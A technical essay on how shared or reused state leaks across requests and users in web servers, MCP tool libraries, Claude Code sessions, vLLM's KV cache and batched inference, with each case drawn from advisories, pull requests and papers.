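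GitHub's main application ran on Unicorn, a web server that kept one object for the details of the current request, including its cookies. Unicorn emptied this object between requests instead of creating a new one. That was safe as long as no code held on to the object after its request had finished. GitHub then moved a routine check of users' enabled features into a background thread to make pages faster. When an error occurred in that thread, the error-reporting code collected details of the current request through a reference to the shared object. The leak needed three requests in a particular order:

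1. An anonymous visitor's request starts and gives the error-reporting code a reference to the shared object.
2. An error occurs in the background thread, and the error report copies that reference.
3. Ana's request starts, and Unicorn puts her details in the shared object.
4. The error-reporting code looks for the visitor's identity. The visitor had none, so the code tries to authenticate them now and finds Ana's cookie.
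5. Ana's request finishes. Ben's request starts, and the server authenticates him correctly.
6. The background thread finishes its own authentication by writing Ana's session cookie into the shared object, which now holds Ben's details.
7. Ben receives his own page with Ana's cookie, and his next click counts as hers.

GitHub's engineers had noticed that error reports from background threads could include details of an unrelated request. This was a symptom of the sharing that caused the leak, but they considered it harmless because they believed that every request had its own data.

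In its first notice, GitHub (2021) reported that the fault was present for less than two weeks in total between 8 February and 5 March, and that it affected under 0.001% of logged-in sessions. That is close to the later rate of misdelivered Copilot responses, but a misdelivered cookie can do more harm because it gives the recipient access to the account until the cookie expires or somebody revokes it. Anything Ben did with Ana's cookie would also appear in the site's records as her work.

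The logs did contain one clue, a single session used from two internet addresses at around the same time, but it would appear only if the recipient used the cookie. GitHub removed the background thread on 5 March and spent three days searching its logs, but could not rule out that some cookies had gone to the wrong person and never been used. On 8 March it patched Unicorn to stop the sharing and logged everyone out.

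### Two agents that both count from zero

Agents have sessions with their tools as well as with their users. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server provides tools, such as a search of a company's files, and many agents can share one server.

The security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (GitHub, February 2026) described two faults in the official TypeScript library for building such servers. The library uses a transport object to manage a client's connection and a server object to run the tools. Each client should have its own pair, but versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 let developers reuse either object across clients without warning.

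A transport keeps a table that links each request's ID to the connection waiting for the answer. The library's standard client numbers its messages from zero, so two agents sharing a transport soon use the same IDs. If agent A is waiting for the answer to its request 3 when agent B sends its own request 3, B's entry in the table replaces A's, and A's result goes to B. Checking request IDs would not reveal the error, because B did send a request with that ID.

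The fault in the server object was similar. The object kept a reference to only one transport, and when a second client connected, the new transport silently replaced the old one. Progress reports and questions that a tool sent back mid-task could then go to the wrong agent. The advisory is inconsistent about final results. According to its introduction to this fault, they are routed correctly. According to its detailed analysis, they are affected "in most cases", because if a request arrives after another client has connected, the response is misrouted and the sender times out. The detailed analysis is more credible because it follows the code step by step, but the checklist for developers repeats the introduction's more reassuring claim.

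The advisory classes the flaw as a race condition. This fits the mixed-up answers, which require two clients to have requests with the same number open at once, but it fits less well for notices that a server sends unprompted. Those always went to the client that had connected last, so with several clients connected, the fault could occur without unlucky timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists a severity of 7.1 out of 10. The advisory does not name any service where the flaw leaked data.

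Agent B might act on A's search results as if they answered its own query. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), a notice about a package that relied on the faulty library, adds that clients could share "authentication context". If so, one agent's tool call might have run with another user's permissions, and the tool's records would name the wrong person. Version 1.26.0 of the library throws an error when a developer reuses a connected server object, or reuses a transport in stateless mode. Some services that had been leaking data unnoticed will have stopped working after the update.

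Asana's MCP exposure of 2025 looks like a plain isolation fault, in which a system fails to keep customers apart regardless of timing. Asana, which makes work-management software, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that users of the server might have been able to see other organisations' data. According to UpGuard (2025), a security firm that quoted Asana's notice to customers, the exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions, and the bug seems to have been present since the first release. Asana attributed the exposure to a bug in its code, not a hack. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Nothing in the quoted notice suggests a race, but Asana did not explain the mistake there, so the classification is tentative.

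Lyons reported in The Register that the server was offline for nearly two weeks. Asana notified every customer whose users had used the server, offered them logs, and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. That may be hard if an agent read the data, since it could have copied another customer's task list into a summary, a document or its own saved transcript.

### An agent that lost its reasons

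Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, a fault in Anthropic's Claude Code made the model lose its earlier reasoning. Claude Code mishandled state within a single session. The fault was not a race condition and leaked nothing between users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that at every step the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Once a session has been idle long enough for the cached prompt to expire, the whole history is charged at full price with the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token session after an hour and a single message uses a significant share of their allowance.

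Anthropic's remedy was to shorten the history at that moment. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to send the API an instruction to clear the old reasoning once, then go back to sending the full history. Instead, it repeated the instruction with every later request until the program closed, and each time the API kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

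Suppose an agent spends the morning finding out why a test fails and decides to leave a shared file alone because other programs depend on it. When the user returns from lunch, the model can still see its edits and the results of its commands, but it has lost the reasoning behind them and may well start changing the shared file. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model also lost the reasoning for the current step, but it kept working. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

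The fault also increased the processing that the change was meant to reduce. Each clearing altered the prompt, so later requests no longer matched the cached copy and had to be processed again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and test suites rarely include a delay that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to notice. One affected how Anthropic's internal version queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

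Some customers routinely returned to idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Users' reports led Anthropic to the fault, but they were hard to interpret. Complaints about quality had begun in early March, before this bug existed, because Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. A third change, an instruction to write more briefly, reduced quality again from 16 to 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and neither staff use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the lost reasoning. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible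 examples. Afterwards, it ran its automated reviewer on the original code change. When given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### What the transcript holds and what the model had

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's machine, and anyone investigating the agent's behaviour will probably start there. Could a transcript from those two weeks contain reasoning that the model no longer had?

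This can happen because, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the API removes the chosen blocks of reasoning after a request arrives and before the model reads it, while the client keeps the unmodified history. Claude Code's faulty instruction used this feature, so reasoning written in the morning could remain in the client's history all afternoon while the model worked without it.

In most cases there would have been little reasoning to read. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that customers never receive the model's raw reasoning. They get a block containing an encrypted copy and either a summary written by a different model or no text. Cherny, posting as bcherny on Hacker News in April 2026, wrote that Claude Code hid the reasoning by default and that locally stored transcripts did not contain it unless users switched summaries on. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking"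 output is not authentic*, reports that his own logs contained a 600-character signature and no text.

A typical transcript from an affected session would have contained encrypted blocks that only Anthropic could read. Users who had switched summaries on could have had a readable summary of reasoning that the model had since lost. These are inferences from how the parts work, and Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss saved transcripts. Direct proof would require comparing a transcript from an affected session with the prompts the model received.

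Cherny pointed out the opposite gap, in which reasoning missing from stored transcripts could still be available to the model. He was answering an analysis of such transcripts that found a steep fall in reasoning. An empty block therefore doesn't show whether the model still had the reasoning on the next turn or the API had cleared it.

This affects how much weight to give an audit by Stella Laurenzo, which InfoQ describes. She examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Her evidence for the shift towards editing first is the tool calls, which the files record. Her finding that Claude reasoned less deeply is weaker wherever it relies on the visible text of the reasoning.

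The API's response includes a field that lists each edit, for example that the API removed three turns of reasoning and 15,000 tokens, so a client that saves this field can find out what was cleared. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* lists the contents of Claude Code's transcripts as messages, tool uses and results, records of requests to the model, and metadata. It does not specify whether the transcripts include these edit reports, and the transcript format changes between versions. Cached token counts are rougher evidence. Clearing reasoning invalidates the cached prompt from that point on, so a long run of turns with unusually few cached tokens after an idle hour would fit the April fault.

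Similar gaps arise when everything works as intended. Customers can set the API to clear old tool results. By default, it does this once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps only the three most recent results. The model gets a placeholder for each cleared result, while the client still has the original. An investigator who reads in a log that the agent opened a file containing a warning might conclude that the agent ignored the warning 50 steps later, even though the file's contents were no longer in the prompt. Claude Code can also replace older messages with a summary. When a user resumes such a session, the model gets only the summary and the messages it did not cover.

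A change of model can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the example of a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 and back. Opus cannot read Fable's reasoning, so the API leaves it out of the request to Opus. When the conversation returns to Fable, Fable can read it again. The stored messages stay the same, so only a record of which model answered, or the response's list of dropped blocks, would show that Opus had worked without the reasoning. A router can switch models in this way without any action by the customer's code.

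Claude Code's transcripts can also mix two lines of work. If a user resumes the same session in two terminals, messages from both go into one file in the order they arrive. If one copy of the agent were repairing a login page while the other deleted old test data, the transcript would look like a single agent switching back and forth between the two tasks. The user can avoid this by forking the session, which gives the second copy its own ID and transcript.

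## Cached model state that belongs to another prompt

If the server uses the wrong stored keys and values on a cache hit, the model responds to text that is not in the prompt. The log can record the prompt and answer correctly, with a count of cached tokens that looks normal, and still be wrong about what the model read. Developers have confirmed and fixed some faults of this kind in vLLM, but other reports remain unproven.

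### How the server recognises a block

The hash that identifies a block in vLLM can cover more than text. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the identifier of block *i* is

ID(*i*) = H(ID(*i* − 1), tokens in block *i*, extra inputs),

where H is the hash function. Suppose a block held four words and a prompt began "You are an assistant for the Leeds office". The server would hash the first four words to get the first identifier, then hash that identifier together with "for the Leeds office" to get the second. A prompt with the same second block but a different first block would get a different second identifier. Only full blocks have identifiers. With blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one can reuse only 8.

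*Cache Key Design*, documentation for the small caching project KVBoost, describes two errors that occur when a server hashes only a block's own text and leaves out the previous block's identifier. The model may get keys and values computed for the wrong position in the prompt, or ones that reflect a different conversation.

The server relies only on a matching hash to decide that two blocks are the same. vLLM looks up the hash in a table that maps it directly to a block. The block's entry holds its number, its hash and the number of requests using it, but not its text, so the server can't check the text against the new prompt.

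### Different contents under one identifier

Two different blocks can have the same hash, which is called a collision. A cache of *n* blocks contains about *n*²/2 pairs, and with ideal *b*-bit hashes, each pair matches with probability 1/2^*b*. The chance of at least one accidental collision is therefore about *n*²/2^(*b*+1), provided the result is small. For a billion blocks with 64-bit hashes, this gives 10¹⁸/2⁶⁵, or about 2.7%.

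In the 80-layer example, a billion blocks would take up about 5 petabytes, the memory of some 65,000 GPUs and far more than one server holds. But a cache constantly replaces its contents, so the collision rate per request is more informative. vLLM's developers estimated in their advisory *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) that a cache of 50,000 messages, with prompts averaging 300 tokens, would produce one accidental collision per trillion requests.

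At 16 tokens per block, each message fills about 19 blocks, so the cache holds roughly 940,000 blocks. Comparing a request's 19 blocks with all of them takes about 18 million comparisons, each with a one in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) chance of a collision. A service with a billion requests a day would have one collision about every three years.

That rate assumes nobody is trying to cause a collision. At the time, vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is designed for speed, not to withstand a deliberate search for collisions. The first block of a prompt has no predecessor, so vLLM used the Python value None in its place. The hash of None became a predictable constant in Python 3.12, which made deliberate collisions more feasible, according to *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the fault's entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. In a paper at NDSS 2026, a security conference,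 researchers showed that collisions can make the model process something other than the submitted text.

MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) rates the severity at 2.6 out of 10, based on a slight loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. vLLM's current documentation warns that collisions could "even leak private information" when tenants share a server. The warning is more convincing, because a model working from another tenant's cached text may repeat some of it.

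vLLM fixed the fault in version 0.7.2, released in February 2025. The pull request (a proposed code change) that carried the fix shows how minor the problem seemed: vLLM's reviewers were asked to weigh how invasive the change was against how serious the fault was, and to decide whether it was worth fixing at all. The change made the starting value hard to predict again but kept Python's hash function. The advisory acknowledged that collisions could still occur and that a stronger function such as SHA-256 would be the best protection, at some cost in speed and memory.

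vLLM has since accepted that cost. SHA-256 has been its default from version 0.11. It is a cryptographic hash, designed to make deliberate collisions infeasible, and its 256 bits reduce the estimate for a billion blocks from 2.7% to about 4 in 10⁶⁰. According to the release notes for vLLM's *v0.29.0*, the starting value is now predictable again by default, this time on purpose, because servers that share a cache must compute the same identifiers. With SHA-256 this should matter little. It matters more to operators who choose xxHash, a faster alternative that vLLM also offers and that is not cryptographic.

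A collision also lasts longer than most faults in LLM serving, because every request with the affected prompt will match the wrong block for as long as it stays in the cache. The server then computes later blocks from the wrong one and caches them under identifiers that look correct. An engineer who resends the prompt may get the same wrong answer and conclude that the model is at fault.

### Inputs missing from the identifier

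Leaving an input out of the identifier is a more ordinary error than a collision, and it can cause a wrong match whenever two prompts differ only in that input. For example, vLLM first represents a picture in a prompt as a row of identical placeholder tokens, then replaces them with data from the picture during prefill. If Ana and Ben each upload an X-ray of the same size and ask what it shows, their token numbers are identical. A server that hashed only the tokens could answer Ben's question from the cached state of Ana's X-ray, even without unlucky timing or an attacker.

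vLLM therefore adds a hash of the image to the identifier of every block that contains part of it. It does something similar for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to one customer's needs, because the same words produce different keys and values under different adapters. Each new kind of input needs the same treatment, and a developer who adds one has to remember it.

The salt, which restricts reuse to chosen requests, is also an extra input. Omitting it weakens privacy, because a faster response can reveal that somebody else sent the same text. The model still gets the right keys and values, since users who share a block have identical text up to that point. Version 0.29.0 of vLLM fixed a case in which the server did not forward the salt for "content parts", the separate pieces of text or media that make up some messages. Before the fix, some customers who had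 asked for isolation may not have had it.

A server can produce the wrong result from the right block if it uses the block incorrectly. vLLM's prefix caching is designed not to change the model's outputs, as its documentation says, but some releases have had bugs that did. Version 0.29.0 also corrected a calculation that merged partial attention results, because the model's scores for possible next tokens differed after a cache hit. The same release corrected how certain models handled positions on a cache hit. In such cases, an investigator would find the expected block in the cache but could not reproduce the answer without using that block.

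### A block that changes hands after the lookup

vLLM keeps a finished request's blocks findable until it needs the space, so a block can be available for reuse as cached text while also being free for a new request to overwrite. NVIDIA's *core.inference.contexts.kv_block_allocator* documents the same arrangement in NVIDIA's own engine. This arrangement uses memory well, but once the server finds a block, it has to claim it before another request takes it. In vLLM, claiming a block means raising its count of users from zero to one and removing it from the queue of free blocks.

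Programmers call a fault in the gap between these steps a time-of-check to time-of-use race. AbhiOnGithub's *Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, submitted to vLLM in March 2026 as pull request 37164, proposes a fix for one such race, which another report, issue 37076, had raised as a possibility. The alleged sequence is as follows:

| Request A | Request B | Block X |
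|---|---|---|
| Finds the start of its prompt in block X | | Free, still holding the cached text |
| | Needs memory and takes block X | Loses its identifier |
| Claims block X from the earlier lookup | Fills block X with its own keys and values | In use by both requests |
| Reads B's data as the start of its own prompt | | In use by both requests |

If this happened, the model would answer A's prompt using part of B's conversation, and the answer could contain B's information. The log would show A's prompt and a normal cache hit. No identifiers would have collided, because the match was correct when the server made it.

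However, the scheduler code quoted in the pull request does not seem to allow this order. It goes through the waiting requests one at a time, looking up each request's cached blocks and then claiming them, so B's turn should come only after A has claimed block X. AbhiOnGithub writes that the scheduler processes other requests between A's two steps, but does not identify a code path that would do this. The pull request's test checks that block X has a user immediately after the lookup. This confirms that the proposed change closes the gap between lookup and claim, but not that another request could ever run in that gap.

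The change would have the server claim each block as part of the lookup. This is sensible protection even if the race cannot occur today, because a later scheduler change could make it possible. But an automated reviewer pointed out that if a user cancelled a request between the two steps, the server might never release the claimed blocks and would slowly run out of memory. By 23 May 2026, the pull request was still open and conflicted with newer code. No maintainer had commented on whether the race was real, so the report remains unconfirmed.

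A similar fault occurred in the vLLM code that copies blocks from the GPU to other memory. When this code made room for a group of blocks, it could discard blocks from that same group. A correction merged on 4 March 2026 makes the code mark those blocks as protected before it makes room (Schaffer, 2026).

A single scheduling loop also can't prevent every race, because the GPU carries out its work later, from its own queues. The scheduler may issue two operations in the right order, but the GPU can perform them in the wrong order if they are on separate queues. cctry (2026) fixed a race in SGLang between writing the list of cache positions and reading the cache. A reviewer noted that turning off SGLang's overlapping of scheduling and computation would not avoid the race, because the GPU work starts asynchronously in any case. vLLM 0.29.0 similarly enforced the order between loading blocks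 from ordinary memory and computing with them.

Some of these races cause a visible crash. A bug report for kvcached, which lets several model servers share one pool of GPU memory, describes a server that checks for free space but loses it to another server before allocating it. The allocation returns nothing, and the first server crashes. This is a nuisance for users, but for anyone who relies on the logs it is much better than an answer computed from the wrong memory.

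### Old contents in reused memory

The most serious allegation concerns memory that the server assigns correctly but that still holds old data. In April 2026, a user of the vulnerability database VulDB submitted *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, also the subject of issue 39146 on vLLM's GitHub page. vLLM returns memory blocks to the free pool without erasing them. The reporter claimed that the model can then answer the next request from a previous user's data, and might even repeat that data word for word. According to the submission, this required neither special configuration nor prefix caching.

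vLLM does leave old data in the blocks of most models, but that alone does no harm. A request writes its own keys and values into a block before using them, and a mask excludes the positions it has not yet filled. If a 20-token prompt occupies two 16-token blocks, the last 12 positions may still contain someone else's data, and the mask should cancel them. The claim therefore depends on whether the old data can get past the mask.

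vadiklyutiy (2026), in *Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU*, traced a gradual loss of accuracy in hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to data left in reused cache blocks. These models combine attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep only a summary of earlier tokens, and both kinds of layer take blocks from the same pool. Mamba layers store 32-bit numbers, while the attention layers store 16-bit or 8-bit ones. When an attention layer received a block that a Mamba layer had used, it could therefore read some of the leftover bits as "not a number" (NaN), a marker for an undefined result.

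Many attention programs apply the mask by multiplying unused positions by zero. This cancels any ordinary number, but zero times NaN (an undefined value) is still NaN, so the NaN spread to other requests that used the block. vLLM merged a fix on 10 March 2026 that fills newly assigned attention blocks with zeros in hybrid models.

The first version of the fix erased blocks as soon as a request released them. A reviewer noticed that this would also destroy the prefix cache, since released blocks hold the text that later requests reuse. vadiklyutiy then changed the fix to erase a block only when the server assigns it for new data.

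This confirmed case gives the VulDB report some support, because it shows that data left over from one request can corrupt another's output. But NaN produces garbage and carries no information about what the earlier user wrote, whereas the VulDB report alleged that a stranger's conversation could appear in the output. That would require the model to read old keys and values as if they were valid, which means a faulty mask or a faulty block table.

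Ordinary models may also have the NaN problem. vadiklyutiy suspected that normal attention could produce NaN in rare cases. AjAnubolu (2026) relied on the same mechanism in *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models* (pull request 39283), a first proposed fix for issue 39146. The fix would extend the zeroing to ordinary models.

A second proposal, pull request 43741, came with tests. In *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec to fix non-deterministic output*, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org replayed recorded sequences of requests on unmodified vLLM 0.19.0 at temperature zero. The model always picks the highest-scoring token at this setting, so identical prompts might be expected to get identical answers. Every expected difference in output recurred in two of the sequences, three in one and five in the other. In a third, 6 of 15 requests gave varying answers.

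These tests show that the outputs changed, but not that old memory caused the change. Requests in the same batch can affect how each other's calculations are rounded, and a tiny difference in a score can change which token ranks first. This effect can be repeatable if the requests arrive in the same pattern each time, so the original reporter's getting the same result in 10 out of 10 runs does not rule it out. Running the same sequences with the fix installed, to see whether the differences stopped, would have been a stronger test. ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org had not done this, and said it would require building vLLM from source.

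The entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE-2026-7141, has changed in the same direction. On 1 May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), Spain's copy of the entry, identified a patch and recommended installing it. By 25 August, the version at GCVE (2026) was labelled "disputed" and stated that the proposed patch had not fixed the issue. It also quoted an unnamed third party who thought ordinary batching could explain the differences. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed it as disputed on 28 October, with a low severity score of 2.9.

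If the patch erased the blocks and the outputs still varied, leftover contents can't have been the whole cause. This is better evidence against the claim than the third party's explanation, which only offers an alternative. But it isn't decisive, because the patch may have missed some of the blocks it should have erased.

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which is meant to give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Differences that persist in this mode would be harder to blame on batching, and a separate report, issue 39589, describes exactly that. According to parasol-aser, in *Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, the reporter got up to seven different answers in 20 runs at temperature zero. Batch-invariant mode did not help. Nor did turning off prefix caching or applying AjAnubolu's fix.

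parasol-aser proposed a different cause, leftover block numbers instead of leftover contents. The server keeps the block tables of running requests as rows that it reuses. When a short request takes over the row of a longer one, the old block numbers remain at the end. If the attention program read too far along the row, it would follow those numbers to blocks that another request might be using at that moment. This would be real contamination between users, and zeroing new blocks would not prevent it.

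parasol-aser wrote that the program could read too far when prompts of different lengths arrived together, but did not show it happening. The test plan lists no differences in 200 runs after the fix as an expected result, not a measured one. Batch-invariant mode has also had its own problems. vLLM 0.29.0 disabled one calculation that was unsuitable for the mode, though this affected models spread over several GPUs and may be unrelated to issue 39589.

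All three proposals were still open when their discussions were last updated, between April and June 2026, and no maintainer had ruled on them. AjAnubolu's and ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org's also conflicted with newer code. vLLM 0.26.0 still erased blocks only for models with Mamba layers, so it had not adopted either zeroing proposal. The maintainers have therefore confirmed the fault in hybrid models, but not the claim that ordinary models read old conversations.

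### What it costs to erase the memory

Erasing every reused block would remove the suspicion about old contents whether or not the claim is true, so the cost matters. ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org measured it on an A100, an older GPU, with a model of only half a billion parameters and 30 requests at each level of load:

| Requests at once | Median delay without and with zeroing (ms) | Slowest 1% without and with zeroing (ms) | Tokens per second without and with zeroing |
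|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,429 → 2,487 | 2,720 → 3,379 | 51.5 → 49.7 |
| 5 | 2,591 → 2,635 | 2,648 → 2,698 | 48.9 → 47.8 |
| 10 | 2,590 → 2,646 | 2,633 → 2,783 | 49.0 → 46.7 |
| 20 | 2,632 → 2,715 | 2,667 → 2,816 | 48.4 → 45.8 |

The median delay rose by between 1.7% and 3.2%. The largest increase was 24%, for the slowest 1% of requests when they ran one at a time, but this is weak evidence because the slowest 1% of 30 requests is in effect a single request. ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org concluded that the difference narrows at higher load, but the throughput loss grew from 2.2% with five requests at once to 5.4% with twenty.

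vadiklyutiy had found a much smaller cost on a B200, a newer GPU. Erasing about 515 blocks, or 920 MiB, during prefill took 170 microseconds, about 1% of the pass. During decode, when requests need few new blocks, it took 15 microseconds, or 0.1%. A full test with the large Qwen3.5 model showed no measurable loss of throughput, with results varying by about 2% either way. Ting Sun, another contributor, later found an unintended cost of the merged fix. On models without Mamba layers, vLLM kept adding to a list of new blocks that it never emptied, so the server's ordinary memory slowly filled up.

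The two sets of measurements differ by more than the hardware is likely to explain. In the A100 test, with requests run one at a time, an answer of about 125 tokens took 58 milliseconds longer with erasing. That is nearly half a millisecond per pass, some 30 times vadiklyutiy's figure for decode, but much of it may be noise because the test used so few requests. vadiklyutiy timed the erasing itself and also tested a large model under heavy load, so the lower figures are a better guide to the slowdown a commercial provider would see. By those figures, erasing takes 1% of prefill time and a smaller share of decode time, so a provider that serves many tenants could reasonably erase reused blocks as a precaution, without waiting for the dispute over issue 39146 to end.

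## How other requests in a batch change an output

The same prompt can get different answers from a quiet server and a busy one, even when every cached block is correct and the temperature is zero. The number of requests being processed together changes how the server rounds its sums, which very slightly changes the model's scores for the possible next tokens. Other requests affect the answer only through this rounding, and none of their text enters it.

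### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A machine that kept three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and store 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's article from September 2025, gives a more extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

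0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

When a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, the result is 0, because 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer stores for 10²⁰. If it subtracts the two large numbers first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

LLMs can run into this problem with much smaller numbers because they usually calculate with only 16 bits per number. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 in this format is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway to 1.0078125, so it rounds up. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

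A model adds up thousands of numbers at each stage of its calculation, and the GPU divides the work among many cores. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. With only one or two requests, that would leave most cores idle, so the GPU splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. This is faster, but it adds the same numbers in a different order.

A cache hit can have the same effect. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a server handles keys and values 32 tokens at a time. It would process 128 new tokens in four groups. If 80 of them were already cached and handled separately, it would need five groups, three for the cached tokens and two for the other 48. A tiny change in the scores after a cache hit is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the server used a stale block.

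Thinking Machines Lab argues convincingly that the variation does not come from a race condition, although engineers have often blamed one. In the race-condition explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues give, GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to a running total as they arrive. Generating text normally involves no operation that works this way, and when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would give exactly the same answers. But users can't control what other people send or when, so the result they get still depends on timing, even when the server is working correctly.

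### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A slight change in the scores changes which token the model picks only when the top two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can diverge from that point.

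Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured in *LLM-42* how soon batching changes an answer. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then with batching at a load of six requests per second. Each answer was 512 tokens long. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

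Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared only 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true. The other versions must have come from later points where two or more tokens were almost equally likely.

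The company then replaced the GPU programs, called kernels, with "batch-invariant" versions, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the differences.

### How often it matters

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both changes in wording, which are usually harmless, and wrong answers. They gave two models the 1,319 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark at temperature zero, using SGLang's standard settings. They sent the problems eight at a time, then 64, then all at once.

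| Across the three loads | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy at each load | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

Accuracy hardly changed because some answers became right while others became wrong. Someone who looked only at the overall score would not notice that individual answers depended on the load.

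vLLM's standard settings also let the batch affect the result. Xin and colleagues repeated requests while changing the neighbouring requests or the cached share of the prompt, and compared the exact probabilities of the first 16 tokens. With Llama-3.1-70B, vLLM's results changed in 19 of 24 tests, and SGLang's in 9 of 26. With the Qwen model, they changed in only 2 of 23 and 5 of 26, so the effect varies a good deal between models and servers.

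A small difference has more chances to grow during long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. The standard deviation across these combinations was 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. These figures overstate the effect of batching because the hardware changed too. The competition also has only 30 questions, so each one is worth over three percentage points. Both variations disappeared on this test when the researchers used 32-bit numbers throughout.

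Agents are even more exposed, because one different word can lead to a different command, and the result of that command goes into the next prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents at temperature zero. Half of the DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by token 56, and half of the Qwen3-32B runs by token 32. *LEAP* (2026) tested a method in which one model proposes an agent's next actions and the main model checks them. When the main model checked several contexts at once, the agent's course of action differed from that of the main model alone on all 20 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. With less sharing, the two matched on 8 of the 20. Success rates rose in some comparisons and fell in others, so the changes did not make the agents clearly better or worse.

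In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar found that batching occasionally changes whether a model refuses a request. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes of behaviour, but a closer check confirmed only 17, or 0.16% of the full set. In a separate test on 55 selected cases, standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the changes, and vLLM with batch invariance enabled reproduced none. Across 15 models, Kadadekar found no sign that batching affects safety behaviour more than other abilities. The rate is low, but a single test of a borderline prompt can't show that a model will always refuse it.

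### What it costs to remove the effect

Batch invariance makes a server slower because the server can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than standard vLLM.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) appeared the same month and reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's new deterministic mode. In 50 trials, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different answers to one prompt, while the new mode gave the same answer every time. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

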